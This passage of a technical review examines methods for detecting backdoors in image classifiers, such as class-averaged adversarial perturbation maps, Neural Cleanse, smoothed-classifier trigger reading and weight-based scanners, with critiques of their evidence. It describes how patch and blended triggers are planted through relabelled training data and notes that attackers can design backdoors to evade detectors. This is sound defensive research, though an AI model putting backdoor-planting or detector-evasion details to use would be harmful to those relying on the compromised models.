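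The trigger may still fail to appear. If a hidden unit responds only when most of the trigger is present, its output and gradient are both zero on a clean picture. The gradient then gives the attack no information about the trigger unless an earlier step or added noise activates the unit. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) give another reason in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*. A picture with the trigger is an adversarial example of the poisoned network, but an ordinary network has many other adversarial examples, and the attack may find one of those instead.

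### Patches in a fixed place

Borji trained a small convolutional network on clean MNIST digits and kept it as the reference model. To make the suspect model, he took 2,000 random images of one digit, about a third of that class, added a small patch to each and changed their labels to another digit. The other images of the source digit kept their labels. He then fine-tuned the clean network on the altered data. He did this for four pairs of digits: 8 to 9, 0 to 3, 4 to 7 and 2 to 5. Both models classified more than 95% of clean test digits correctly, but the suspect model classified almost all patched images of the source digit as the target digit.

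Borji then computed bias maps for both models with Algorithm I, which attacks towards each class in turn. For the attack from 8 to 9, he started from one blank image. The suspect model's map for 9 was bright in the top right corner, where the patch had been, but the clean model's map was dark there. He saw similar differences for all four pairs when he started from real digits or white noise, with 1,000 samples and 10 iterations. The maps for the other digits looked similar in both models.

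The map made from the blank image is a single adversarial example, so it provides little evidence about averaging, but it does provide some about the backdoor. Only eights carried the patch in training, so the network could have learned to respond to the patch only when it appeared next to an 8. The patch appeared in the map even though the blank image contained no 8, which suggests that the network had learned to associate the patch itself with 9. Borji could have checked this by adding the patch to other digits, but he reports tests only on the source digit.

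Comparing maps by eye becomes impractical when there are many classes, so Borji also computed the Euclidean distance between the two models' maps for each class $c$:

$$D_c = \left\| B_c^{\mathrm{suspect}} - B_c^{\mathrm{reference}} \right\|$$

Here $B_c$ is the bias map. The distances peaked at either the source or the target digit. A high distance for a class therefore suggested that the backdoor involved that class, but did not show whether the class was the source or the target.

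Some of the distance may not come from the patch, because Borji's maps also contain the starting digits. If the two models classify the attacked digits differently, their groups contain different mixtures of starting digits, and the distance grows even if the perturbations are identical. Comparing mean perturbations for the same pictures would remove this problem.

Algorithm II, which also sets a source class, was meant to identify both the source and target classes of the backdoor. In the maps for the attack from 8 to 9, the patch appeared whenever the target was 9, whatever the source. When the source was 8 and the target was another digit, it appeared only sometimes.

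The formula for Algorithm II explains this pattern. Suppose that brightening a patch pixel raises the score for 9 by $a$ and lowers the score for 8 by $b$. The attack follows the gradient of the target score minus the source score. Brightening the pixel raises this difference by $a + b$ for the pair 8 to 9, by $a$ for the other pairs that end in 9, and by $b$ for the other pairs that start from 8. In a grid of maps with one row per source and one column per target, the patch should appear along the row for 8 and the column for 9. Borji's maps fit a strong effect on the score for 9 and a weak or inconsistent one on the score for 8. The cell where that row and column cross would not stand out, because FGSM discards the size of the gradient.

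### Patches in random places and faint changes

In a second experiment, Borji placed the patch at random in blank areas of the picture. The map for 9 then showed C-shaped patterns all over, matching the shape of the patch. The distances were more erratic than before and identified the affected digits only in some cases.

Borji expected more samples to help, since the patch could now be in many more places. More samples would reduce the noise in the map but would not make the patch stronger. If each attack drew one patch in one of 50 separate places, the average would show each patch at a fiftieth of its full brightness, however many pictures were averaged.

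His third experiment used fainter changes. He either multiplied the pixel values of the source image by 2 or blended in a randomly chosen image of the target digit:

$$x' = x_{\mathrm{source}} + 0.1\, x_{\mathrm{target}}$$

For both versions of the attack from 8 to 9, the difference between the models seemed larger for 9 than for other digits, and the distances showed the same pattern. But Borji calls the maps "not very clear" and writes that the result "needs further investigation".

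He had good reason to be cautious. Only a tiny fraction of the altered eights were classified as 9, so the backdoors had mostly failed. The network had also been fine-tuned on 2,000 barely altered eights labelled as 9, which alone could blur the boundary between 8 and 9 and change the map for 9, whether or not the trigger worked. Fine-tuning another copy of the clean network on 2,000 unaltered eights labelled as 9 would have shown whether the wrong labels alone could explain the change.

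Averaging also works poorly on these changes. Doubling an image adds a second copy of it, so the added pattern differs from one 8 to the next, and averaging these patterns gives an ordinary mean 8. The blended change averages to a faint mean 9. A clean model's map for class 9 is also likely to contain something like a 9, so an analyst could hardly recognise the faint 9 as a trigger.

### Earlier tests with noise averages

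Borji and Lin had already looked for patches by averaging noise. They trained one network on MNIST after adding a 3-by-3-pixel x-shaped patch to the top left corner of half the zeros and relabelling those images as 1. For a second network, they added a C-shaped patch to the top right corner of half the eights and relabelled those as 9. Both networks classified clean test digits almost perfectly and misclassified the patched ones. The noise averages showed strong activity where the patches had been and otherwise resembled the averages for a clean network.

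They repeated the test on CIFAR-10, adding an H-shaped patch to half the bird images and labelling those images as cats. They again reported that the noise average revealed the patch. This is the only backdoor experiment on photographs in either paper, and it used noise rather than adversarial examples.

Average gradients showed the patch less clearly. After the attack, the average over the MNIST training images was only slightly active there. The cause may be the cross-entropy loss, which gives little weight to images that the network already classifies confidently. Noise averages avoid this problem because they count every image equally, and a targeted attack avoids most of it because its loss is large until the image reaches the target.

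In another version, Borji and Lin added the patch to all the eights and labelled them as 9 before averaging the gradients. The average for 9 then showed that brightening the patch lowered the loss. An investigator could not normally do this, because it requires knowing the trigger in advance.

### How strong is the evidence?

The experiments with fixed patches show that a visible trigger can appear in the maps of a small network trained on digits. A user who has downloaded a model needs to know whether it has a backdoor, and these experiments do not show that the comparison can tell backdoored models from clean ones.

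The main weakness is the choice of models. Borji fine-tuned the suspect model from the reference model, so the two differed only through the extra training. The patch is easy to see because little else changed. Attacks transferred poorly between some of Stevinson and colleagues' toy networks, which suggests that two clean networks trained from different random starts could differ in many parts of their maps.

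Borji did not compare two independently trained clean models, so his paper does not show how large the distances are without a backdoor. Borji and Lin's networks help a little, because they do not describe the attacked networks as fine-tuned versions of the clean one, and the maps still looked similar away from the patch. But they judged the similarity by eye and used noise averages.

In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested BARBIE, a detector that uses a set of clean models to set the limits of normal behaviour. It caught 88% of the backdoored models but also wrongly flagged 59% of the 210 clean ones. They suggest that the clean models, which they had trained from different random starts, varied too much for those limits to be reliable.

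The Euclidean distance is also a poor measure for a small trigger. The distance between two maps is 1.5 if nine patch pixels differ by 0.5 and the rest are identical, but it is also about 1.5 if all 784 pixels differ by 0.054, which is too little to notice by eye. The largest difference within any small square of the map would separate the two cases better.

A fine-tuned suspect is realistic, since people often adapt a public model and share the result. The original can then serve as the reference if it has the same classes. The right control is to fine-tune the original on clean data for the same number of steps and measure how much the maps change. Borji did not include this control, set a threshold for calling a model suspicious, report a false-alarm rate, or test the adversarial version on natural images. He presents the work as a proof of concept and expects data sets like CIFAR-10 to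 need more sophisticated methods, such as outlier detection.

### Scoring an outlier

The usual outlier score in this field comes from Wang and colleagues, who used it for the sizes of reconstructed triggers. It also works for distances between maps. The score uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of how far the values lie from their own median:

$$\mathrm{score}(D_c) = \frac{\left|D_c - \mathrm{median}(D)\right|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}$$

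The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the values follow a normal distribution. Wang and colleagues treat a score above 2 as an outlier.

Here is an invented example with ten digits:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Deviation from 3.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.9 |

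The median distance is 3.1 and the median deviation is 0.1. The score for digit 9 is 2.9 divided by 0.148, or about 19.6. Digit 8 scores only 1.3. Digit 1 scores 2.02, just above the threshold, but its distance is unusually small, and only large distances are suspicious here.

An ordinary standard deviation would hide much of this because, unlike the MAD, it grows with the outlier. The ten distances have a mean of 3.36 and a standard deviation of 0.94, so digit 9 lies only 2.8 standard deviations above the mean. With ten values, no outlier can lie more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, however extreme it is.

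A score of 19.6 shows that digit 9 differs from the other digits in this pair of models, but not that the suspect model has a backdoor. The map for 9 might vary far more between clean networks than the other maps do, for example because few images fall into that class. An analyst could check this by training 20 clean models and measuring each one's distance from the reference for digit 9. With the same score of 19.6, a distance of 6.0 would be strong evidence that something has changed if the clean models' distances ran from 2.7 to 3.4, but unremarkable if they ran from 2.5 to 7.

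Checking many classes also raises the number of false alarms. If the distances in a clean model are normal and independent, each class has a 2.3% chance of scoring above 2 on the high side. About one clean model in five would then have at least one such score with ten classes, and almost two in three would with 43. Finding the right threshold requires measuring distances between clean models.

### Reconstructing a trigger by optimisation

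Neural Cleanse needs no reference model, because it compares the classes of one model with each other. For each class $t$, Wang and colleagues search for a mask $m$, with a value from 0 to 1 for every pixel, and a pattern $p$ to paste through it:

$$x' = (1 - m)\, x + m\, p$$

The search minimises the loss for the target plus a penalty on the size of the mask:

$$\min_{m,\,p} \; \sum_{x} J(\theta, x', t) + \lambda \sum_{i} |m_i|$$

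During the search they adjust $\lambda$ so that the model still assigns more than 99% of clean pictures to the target class when the trigger is added. The search produces one candidate trigger per class. A class is suspicious if its mask is much smaller than the others, as measured by the outlier score.

The search's main advantage over averaging is its size penalty, which removes every pixel the search can do without. A class average spreads over the whole picture, and the analyst has to spot the trigger in it. The search also tests the candidate on many pictures at once, so the result changes the output.

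Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models that classify digits, traffic signs or faces. All six scored above 3, while the matching clean models scored below 2. On MNIST, the original trigger was a white square of 16 pixels, and the reconstruction appeared in the same place with a mask of size 12. In two face-recognition models with a different kind of backdoor, the reconstructions appeared elsewhere in the image and were less than a sixth of the original trigger's size, but they still set off the backdoor. A pattern that sets off a backdoor can therefore look quite unlike the planted trigger, and the same could be true of a pattern in a class average.

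In a model that recognises 1,283 faces, the method flagged the class with the backdoor but also 23 classes without one. It works less well with large triggers, because their size no longer makes them stand out. The largest trigger it could detect on MNIST covered 18% of the image. It also struggles when several classes have backdoors, because none of them is then much of an outlier. On MNIST, it worked only when at most three of the ten classes had backdoors.

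The basic search looks for a trigger that works on pictures from every class. For a backdoor that affects only one source class, Wang and colleagues searched each source-target pair separately, much as Algorithm II does. This detected a planted pair on MNIST, but it multiplies the computation by the number of classes.

Later work found that a small reconstruction does not always mean a backdoor. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse produced a nearly perfect "trigger" for a class that nobody had poisoned. On CIFAR-10, one reconstruction for the class "airplane" looked like an airplane. Class averages can mislead in the same way, since a map towards 9 may show ordinary features of a 9. To avoid this mistake, the paper uses a different kind of reference model, a repaired copy of the suspect model, and checks whether the reconstructed trigger fools the original but not the copy. If both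 models respond to the pattern, it is probably not a backdoor.

### Reading triggers from a smoothed classifier

Sun and colleagues kept the adversarial examples but changed the classifier. Attacks on ordinary networks tend to produce patterns that look like noise, so they first converted the poisoned network $f$ into a smoothed one:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\left(f(h(x + z)) = c\right)$$

Here $z$ is Gaussian noise and $h$ is a separate network that removes noise from images. The smoothed classifier returns the class that $f$ outputs most often over many copies of $x$, each with noise added and then passed through $h$. This doesn't require retraining $f$.

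They then attacked the smoothed classifier with large, untargeted perturbations, estimating each gradient from 16 noisy copies. Because smoothing averages over noisy copies of one picture, rather than over different pictures as a class average does, it keeps a trigger in one piece even when the trigger's position varies between pictures. In their ImageNet experiments, the planted triggers appeared at random places, and the adversarial examples still showed distinct patches of colour.

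A person then picked a suspicious patch, cut it out or copied its colour, and pasted the result onto other pictures. For one classifier with five classes, the original trigger worked on 72.6% of test pictures and the best replacement on 89.2%. Patches cropped at random worked far less often. On clean classifiers, the procedure produced no obvious pattern until the perturbation limit was tripled, and the resulting patches caused few errors.

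In a small user study of how much the smoothing helped, fifteen people with a basic knowledge of machine learning, in three groups of five, judged whether classifiers had backdoors. Those who saw adversarial examples of the smoothed classifier were right 89% of the time, compared with 68% for adversarial examples of the original classifier and 52% for saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most in a clean picture. The percentages are uncertain because the groups were so small, but they suggest that unsmoothed adversarial examples contain some trace of the trigger. Nobody in the study saw a class average, so we don't know whether averaging the unsmoothed examples would have helped as much as smoothing.

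The procedure was designed for patches and depends on a person noticing one. A black and white trigger on pictures of pandas left no clear patch of colour, although Sun and colleagues still built working replacements from it. They excluded triggers that change the whole picture, such as colour filters. Borji's blended digits also change the whole picture, and he had trouble with them too.

### How well detection works in 2026

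Published detection results range from fairly poor to nearly perfect, depending on the test. Yu and colleagues compared several detectors on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean image classifiers, with many kinds of trigger. Their method, DFBScanner, checks the weights and constants of the network's last layer for values that set one class apart, and it uses no images. It looks for such values because a backdoor has to give the target class the highest score whenever the trigger is present.

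Each cell gives the percentage of backdoored models the method detected, then the percentage of clean models it wrongly flagged. GTSRB contains German traffic signs in 43 classes, and TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 100 / 0 | 53 / 18 | 54 / 13 | 70 / 16 |
| DF-TND | 40 / 50 | 20 / 5 | 21 / 9 | 27 / 2 |
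| MM-BD | 60 / 23 | 33 / 29 | 41 / 18 | 34 / 16 |
| BARBIE | 95 / 15 | 86 / 62 | 87 / 62 | 92 / 68 |
| DFBScanner (best version) | 100 / 0 | 88 / 2 | 99 / 0 | 98 / 2 |

Neural Cleanse did much worse on colour pictures than in the original paper. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the range of triggers, since Neural Cleanse was designed mainly for patch triggers and missed more complex ones.

DFBScanner's developers measured its performance themselves, under favourable conditions. They tuned its best version separately for each combination of network type and data set, using 160 clean and 864 backdoored models. On a larger set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, it still detected 97% of the backdoors, but its false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 4%. At that rate, if one model in a hundred has a backdoor, about four out of five alarms are false. Detection rates fall sharply when attackers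 design a backdoor to escape the detector.

One of their tests bears on the missing comparison between clean models. They mixed a few backdoored models into a pool of clean ones and, without a separate set for tuning, looked for models whose last-layer scores differed from the rest of the pool. With one backdoored model for each type of network on CIFAR-10, they found all six and wrongly flagged one of 126 clean models. With a pool like this, analysts can measure how much clean models normally differ, which they cannot do with a single reference model. They could compare class averages in the same way.

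The evidence from other recent papers is less settled. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025) describes a contest in which teams had to tell backdoored image classifiers from clean ones on a private test set, with one minute of computing time per model. The winners reached 79% accuracy, the runners-up 78% and the tenth-placed team 65%. The teams could not tune their methods on the test models, so these results may be a better guide to how well detection works on an unfamiliar model, although the time limit ruled out slower methods.

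Testing standards have risen since Borji's paper, which used four patch attacks, repeated in fixed and random places, and two faint ones. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tests thirteen kinds of attack and counts a detection as correct only if it also names the target class. A distance that peaks at the source digit would fail that test. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) uses more than 6,000 backdoored and 700 clean models, and sets its thresholds to keep false alarms below 5%.

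Current detectors do not appear to use class averages. In their survey of earlier work, Yu and colleagues cover methods that reconstruct triggers, probe individual neurons, train one network to inspect another, or look for anomalies in outputs and weights, but they mention none that averages adversarial examples by class. Some detectors do use adversarial perturbations. DF-TND, for example, starts from random noise and uses perturbations to measure how robust each class is. It detected only 22% of the backdoored models in the comparison, but it does not compute class averages, so this result does not show how well they would work.

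A fair test of class averages would use many independently trained clean and backdoored models, setting the threshold on some and measuring errors on the rest. On MNIST, class averages would have to compete with Neural Cleanse, which detected all 20 backdoored models in the 2026 comparison and raised no false alarms on 22 clean ones. With so few clean models, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 13%.

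## Choosing between averages and single perturbations

Borji's maps showed a planted patch clearly when it stayed in one corner and less clearly when its position varied. The same is true of ordinary features. A class average works well when the images are aligned, so that a given pixel shows the same part of the object in each one, and when the network responds to the same feature throughout the class. MNIST images are roughly aligned because the digits are centred and similar in size. Single perturbations are better when the object's position varies between images, when a class has several distinct appearances, or when the question is about one decision.

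*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) uses pictures of ships to illustrate the problem with averaging. Its heatmaps show how much each pixel contributed to a class score. For some ships the network relied mainly on the wheelhouse, and for others on the sails or the bow. The average heatmap marked only the centre of the image, which reflects where ships tend to appear in photographs more than what the network responds to.

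Single perturbations also have a drawback, because on photographs most look like noise. One remedy is to average over something other than the pictures of a class.

### Averaging over models and noisy copies

Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, provide the strongest evidence that averaging can reveal hidden structure. They did not average over a class. They took one image at a time, attacked it in 270 different ImageNet networks, and repeated each attack on ten copies of the image with slightly different noise:

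$$V(x) = \frac{1}{mn} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=1}^{n} V_i(x + z_{ij})$$

Here $V_i$ is the perturbation computed with network $i$, $z_{ij}$ is Gaussian noise, $m$ is 270 and $n$ is 10, so each result is the mean of 2,700 perturbations. They used untargeted attacks on 200 pictures, ten from each of 20 classes. For comparison, they computed ordinary perturbations with ResNet-50 alone.

In a test of whether people could recognise the averaged perturbations, twelve people labelled each one by choosing among the 20 classes. Before the test, the sign of each perturbation was reversed, and its brightness and contrast were matched to those of typical photographs. On average, people named the class of the original picture 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The test covered only one attack, repeated FGSM. Nobody labelled the single-model perturbations, so the test does not measure how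 much the averaging helped.

The table shows the results of a test with separate networks. It gives the percentage of perturbations from which a network named the original class, first for single-model perturbations and then for averaged ones. The Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool both search for small changes that fool the network. Random guessing would be correct 5% of the time on the ImageNet pictures and 10% on the other two data sets.

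| Data set | Repeated FGSM | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 20 classes | 5.5 / 56 | 4.5 / 38 | 5 / 38 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 / 63 | 10 / 46 | 10 / 21 |
| MNIST | 18 / 57 | 46 / 44 | 17 / 68 |

MNIST is the only data set on which single perturbations do clearly better than chance, and averaging did not improve the result for the Carlini–Wagner attack. Averaging may therefore contribute little to the digit-like shapes in an MNIST map such as Borji's.

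The averaged perturbations also fooled networks. Menn and colleagues reduced each perturbation to its signs, set its size to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and added it to the picture it was computed for. With repeated FGSM, accuracy on three test networks other than ResNet-50 fell from about 81% to 63% with single-model perturbations and to 13% with averaged ones. On ResNet-50, perturbations computed with that network cut accuracy to 0%, while averaged ones cut it to 13%. An analyst studying how to fool a particular network should therefore use perturbations computed with that network.

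To see why the kind of averaging matters, we can split the perturbation of picture $i$ in model $m$ into four parts:

$$\delta_{im} = \mu + a_i + b_m + e_{im}$$

Suppose the perturbation for picture $i$ and model $m$ is the sum $\mu + a_i + b_m + e_{im}$. The term $\mu$ is common to all pictures and models, $a_i$ depends only on the picture, $b_m$ only on the model, and $e_{im}$ on the combination of the two. Averaging one picture's perturbations over many models leaves $\mu + a_i$, which is how a frog's outline can emerge. A class average for one model leaves $\mu + b_m$. A backdoor in one model would contribute to $b_m$, so averaging over 270 models would remove nearly all of it. The results of Menn and colleagues therefore support averaging to reduce noise, but they do not show that a class average reveals what one model has learned.

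Averaging over noisy copies of one picture in one model keeps most of each of the four parts and removes only what changes when a little noise is added. It is therefore the natural choice for explaining a single decision. Menn and colleagues did not test this kind of averaging alone, but they did average over the 270 models without noise. The shapes were fainter but still visible, so the noise had not created them.

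They also left the adversarial examples unclipped. With clipping, a white pixel can only get darker, and reversing the perturbation's sign for display makes that pixel bright again. The displayed perturbation therefore looks more like the original picture, whatever the attack did. In their example, a picture of a lemon, the clipped perturbation had brighter colours and a clearer outline than the unclipped one.

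### Does the visible shape fool the network?

Menn and colleagues tested whether the recognisable shape in an averaged perturbation causes the classifier's errors, or whether it is a by-product of the attack and the remaining noise causes them. They used hand-labelled masks to split each averaged perturbation along the object's outline, then added only the inside part or only the outside part to the original picture. With changes of 0.02, the inside part lowered average accuracy from 81.8% to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack. The outside part lowered it only to between 60.6% and 69.0%, although it covered a somewhat larger area.

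When the size of the change was raised to 0.1 for perturbations averaged over models without noise, accuracy fell to 11.3% with the inside part but levelled off at 61.4% or above with the outside part. These results show that changes to the object reduce accuracy more than changes to the background, but not that the recognisable shape is responsible, because almost any strong pattern might do more harm on the object than beside it. Placing another picture's averaged perturbation inside the same outline would help distinguish the two explanations.

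Different attacks produce similar shapes, which is further evidence that the shapes are not an artifact of one algorithm. Inside the outline, perturbations of the same picture from different attacks had average cosine similarities of 0.13 to 0.31 when they came from one model. Averaging over models and noisy copies raised these to between 0.43 and 0.64. Similar shapes also appeared with two attacks that use no gradients and search by trial and error. Both took far more computation, and one needed about 80 hours per picture, so Menn and colleagues ran it on only ten pictures.

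### Weakening one class and adding another

Menn and colleagues describe two ways a perturbation can change a picture. In the masking effect, the perturbation resembles a negative of the object and lowers the contrast of the features that identify it. They saw this mainly in untargeted attacks. In the generation effect, the perturbation adds features of another class. This was more common in targeted attacks. When they attacked a picture of a Siamese cat towards "tiger", the cat's fur became more orange, its stripes became stronger and its blue eyes turned orange. When they attacked a picture of a hen towards "cock", the hen's crest became larger and redder.

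They chose these pairs because the classes are similar. Between unlike classes, such as a car and a snake, the networks made the change in different ways, and the features tended to cancel in the average. They give no figures for this. The same could happen in a class average, because one network may also change different cars into snakes in different ways. Similar pairs, such as 3 and 8 or hen and cock, are therefore the best places to start.

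Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, had made a similar distinction, but they measured the effect on the scores instead of judging how the perturbation looked. They divided each adversarial example into small squares and removed the perturbation from one square at a time. For square $i$, let $d_{0,i}$ be how much the score of the true class recovers and $d_{t,i}$ how much the score of the target class falls. They then computed

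$$r_i = \log_2 \frac{d_{t,i}}{d_{0,i}}$$

An $r_i$ above 1 means the square mainly promotes the target class, and an $r_i$ below −1 means it mainly suppresses the true class. Values in between count as balanced. For example, if removing a square raises the true score by 0.2 and lowers the target score by 0.8, $r_i$ is 2 and the square mainly promotes the target.

In an attack that changed "Japanese spaniel" to "bullfrog", the suppressing squares lay on the dog's face and the promoting squares lay where the network found evidence for a bullfrog. Suppression alone was a poor way to reach a chosen target. When Xu and colleagues restricted a "flatworm"-to-"knot" attack to the region that mattered for "flatworm", the largest distortion in any square rose from 0.25 to 1.2. The strong masking effect in untargeted attacks is consistent with this, because those attacks only have to move the image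 out of its current class.

Xu and colleagues report that perturbations with the same source and target classes had similar effects on different images. This supports averaging within each source-target pair, although they illustrate the similarity with selected examples and compare the roles of image regions, not the perturbations pixel by pixel. Averaging by target class alone would blur the parts of the perturbations that suppress the source class, because those parts vary with the source.

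Later work on attacks against many models at once partly agrees with Menn and colleagues. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) optimised each perturbation against a group of networks and judged by eye that the results looked more meaningful as the group grew. They also found that simply averaging the gradients of many networks shrank the average towards zero, because the gradients conflicted. Their attacks pushed assorted photographs towards fixed targets such as "cat" and "ship", so many source and target classes were probably unlike each other. The conflict fits what Menn and colleagues saw for such pairs.

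### Clustering before averaging

If a class has several distinct appearances, an analyst can sort its perturbations into groups and average each group separately. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, which sorts heatmaps into groups. It computes a heatmap for every picture in a class and builds a graph in which each heatmap is a point. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that the link between two points is weighted by how similar their heatmaps are. The analyst can then estimate the number of groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix built from these weights, because a large gap between successive eigenvalues is a sign of well-separated groups.

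Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this to a classifier that recognised horses in photographs. It found four strategies:

- detecting a horse and rider
- detecting hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding
- detecting a source tag, a line of text naming where the picture came from, in upright pictures
- detecting the same kind of tag in wide pictures

About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. When the researchers pasted one onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". An average over all the horse pictures would have mixed the classifier's four strategies. The pictures with the tag fell into two clusters, so clusters can also reflect the layout of the pictures.

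The method also showed that a neural network recognised some aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the image, which was usually plain blue because aeroplane pictures show so much sky. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes.

*Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, a 2025 study of brain scans, goes one step further. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) reduces the resolution of the heatmaps, clusters them, and then computes a mean heatmap for each group. The same order of steps would work for adversarial perturbations, but the similarity measure has to preserve their signs. If $u_i$ and $u_j$ are perturbations scaled to length one, a common choice is

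$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|u_i - u_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{1 - u_i \cdot u_j}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the similarity falls off. Opposite perturbations get the lowest possible weight, so they tend to end up in different groups. Taking absolute values first would put them in the same group, and they would cancel again in its average.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) calls the number of clusters a critical decision. An algorithm set to find two clusters will return two even if the perturbations don't form groups. The averages of those two clusters will differ from the overall average in opposite directions, which can be mistaken for a real finding. The analyst should therefore look for a visible property that separates the pictures in the two clusters, sort new pictures by that property, and check whether their perturbations differ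 in the same way.

Clustering pixel maps is less useful when the cause isn't confined to one part of the image. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring medical AI safety*, distinguish well-localised artefacts in medical images, such as rulers and band-aids, from slight shifts in colour or brightness caused by different scanners. A colour shift has no single spot for a heatmap to mark, but an average of signed perturbations might show it as an even tint if the attacks shift the colour the same way in most pictures.

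### Aligning objects and comparing frequencies

When the object moves between pictures but the cause is the same, the analyst can align the perturbations before averaging them. The attack should run on each original picture, because that picture's classification needs explaining. The analyst then finds the object, for example from a labelled box around it, and shifts, rotates and resizes each perturbation so that the objects line up.

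Alignment can remove patterns from the average in two ways. Rotating or resizing a perturbation blends neighbouring pixels, which can erase a fine pattern of alternating signs, so shifts by whole pixels are safer. Alignment also scatters anything at a fixed position in the frame. For example, lining up the horses would move the source tags to different places, and the average could lose the artefact the analyst needed to find. It therefore makes sense to compute the average both with and without alignment.

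Another option is to compare frequencies. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, where low frequencies carry broad shapes and high frequencies carry fine detail. Shifting a perturbation changes where the waves begin but not how strong they are, apart from effects at the edges. An analyst can therefore average the strength of each frequency over a class:

$$A(k) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\hat{\delta}_i(k)\right|$$

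Here $\hat{\delta}_i(k)$ is the Fourier coefficient of perturbation $i$ at frequency $k$. The strengths are never negative, so averaging them doesn't cancel anything, including noise. The average must therefore be compared with the average for other classes or for random perturbations. It also doesn't show where the attack changes the image or whether it makes those areas brighter or darker.

Basile, Karantzas and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency maps reveal the correlation between Adversarial Attacks and Implicit Bias*, used frequencies differently. For each image they trained a mask $M$, with a value between 0 and 1 for every frequency, and filtered the image with it:

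$$x_F = \mathrm{Re}\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(M \odot \mathcal{F}x)\right)$$

$\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. One mask was trained to preserve the correct classification of the clean image, and another to preserve the wrong classification of its adversarial version. A penalty pushed each mask towards zero, so it kept little beyond the frequencies that the network needed.

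On CIFAR-10, the two masks for an image had an average cosine similarity of about 0.49. This alone is weak evidence that the masks are related, because masks have no negative values and so even unrelated ones have a positive cosine. A permutation test of nonlinear correlation gave a p-value of 0.01. The cosines varied greatly between images, with a standard deviation of about 0.27, so the relation between one image's masks may be a poor guide to that of another image in the same class.

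Basile and colleagues then trained one mask for each class to preserve correct answers on clean images and undo attacks that made the classifier predict that class. Filtering images with the mask of the predicted class raised accuracy under one attack from 4% to 78%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 92% to 83%. A summary for a whole class can thus keep useful information even when the position of objects varies between photographs. The researchers do not present this as a complete defence, because an attacker who knew the masks could design perturbations to get past them.

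### How far an input must move

No map is needed if the question is which classes are easiest to attack. Bosman, Münz and colleagues, in *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, measured how large a change each image could withstand. They used a verifier, a program that either proves that no change up to a given size per pixel alters the classification or finds one that does. Running it at different sizes gave a close lower limit on the distance to the decision boundary. An ordinary attack gives only an upper limit, since a smaller successful change may exist.

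The tests covered three MNIST networks, with 100 training images and 100 test images per class. The distributions of distances differed significantly between most classes. The order of the classes also depended on the network, and one network could be more robust than another for one digit but less robust for a different digit. Testing a single perturbation size can hide such differences. With changes of up to 0.012 per pixel, two of the networks classified 94.8% and 93.9% of images correctly, but at 0.04 they classified 40.4% and 71.9% correctly.

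These distances do not show which way an input must move. For a linear classifier, the smallest change per pixel that takes picture $x$ from class $s$ to the boundary with class $t$ is

$$\epsilon^*(x) = \frac{S_s(x) - S_t(x)}{\sum_j \left|w_{t,j} - w_{s,j}\right|}$$

where $j$ runs over the pixels. If we ignore the limits of black and white, every picture moves in the same direction, but pictures with a larger score gap have to move further. In a deep network, two pictures can also be equally far from the boundary and need opposite changes.

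The distances can still help locate groups. Bosman and colleagues measured how far nines had to move to become sixes, and in one network the distances seemed to form three clusters, which they could not explain. The nines in each cluster might need a different change, or they might all need the same change by different amounts. Clustering the perturbations of those nines would help to tell which.

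### A short procedure and a worked case

The following order avoids most unnecessary work:

1. For a question about one decision, use that picture's own perturbation, averaged over noisy copies if it is too noisy to read.
2. For a question about how easily a class can be attacked, compare distances to the boundary.
3. For a question about what a class has in common, group the perturbations by source and target, and compute the average, its coherence and the principal directions.
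4. If a principal direction is strong but nearly absent from the average, cluster the perturbations and average each group.
5. If neither the average nor the principal directions stand out from noise, align the objects or compare frequencies. If that fails too, show a random selection of single perturbations, not the clearest ones.

The third step includes principal directions even when the average looks clear, because a small feature shared by all the perturbations can hide a larger one that cancels out in the average. Suppose a network classifies digits on a mid-grey background, and half of the eights have light strokes and half have dark ones. An analyst attacks 1,000 eights to make the network classify them as 3s. Turning an 8 into a 3 means fading the strokes on its left side, so the attack darkens them in light eights and brightens them in dark ones. If a bright top right corner also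 raises the network's score for 3, the attack brightens that corner in every picture.

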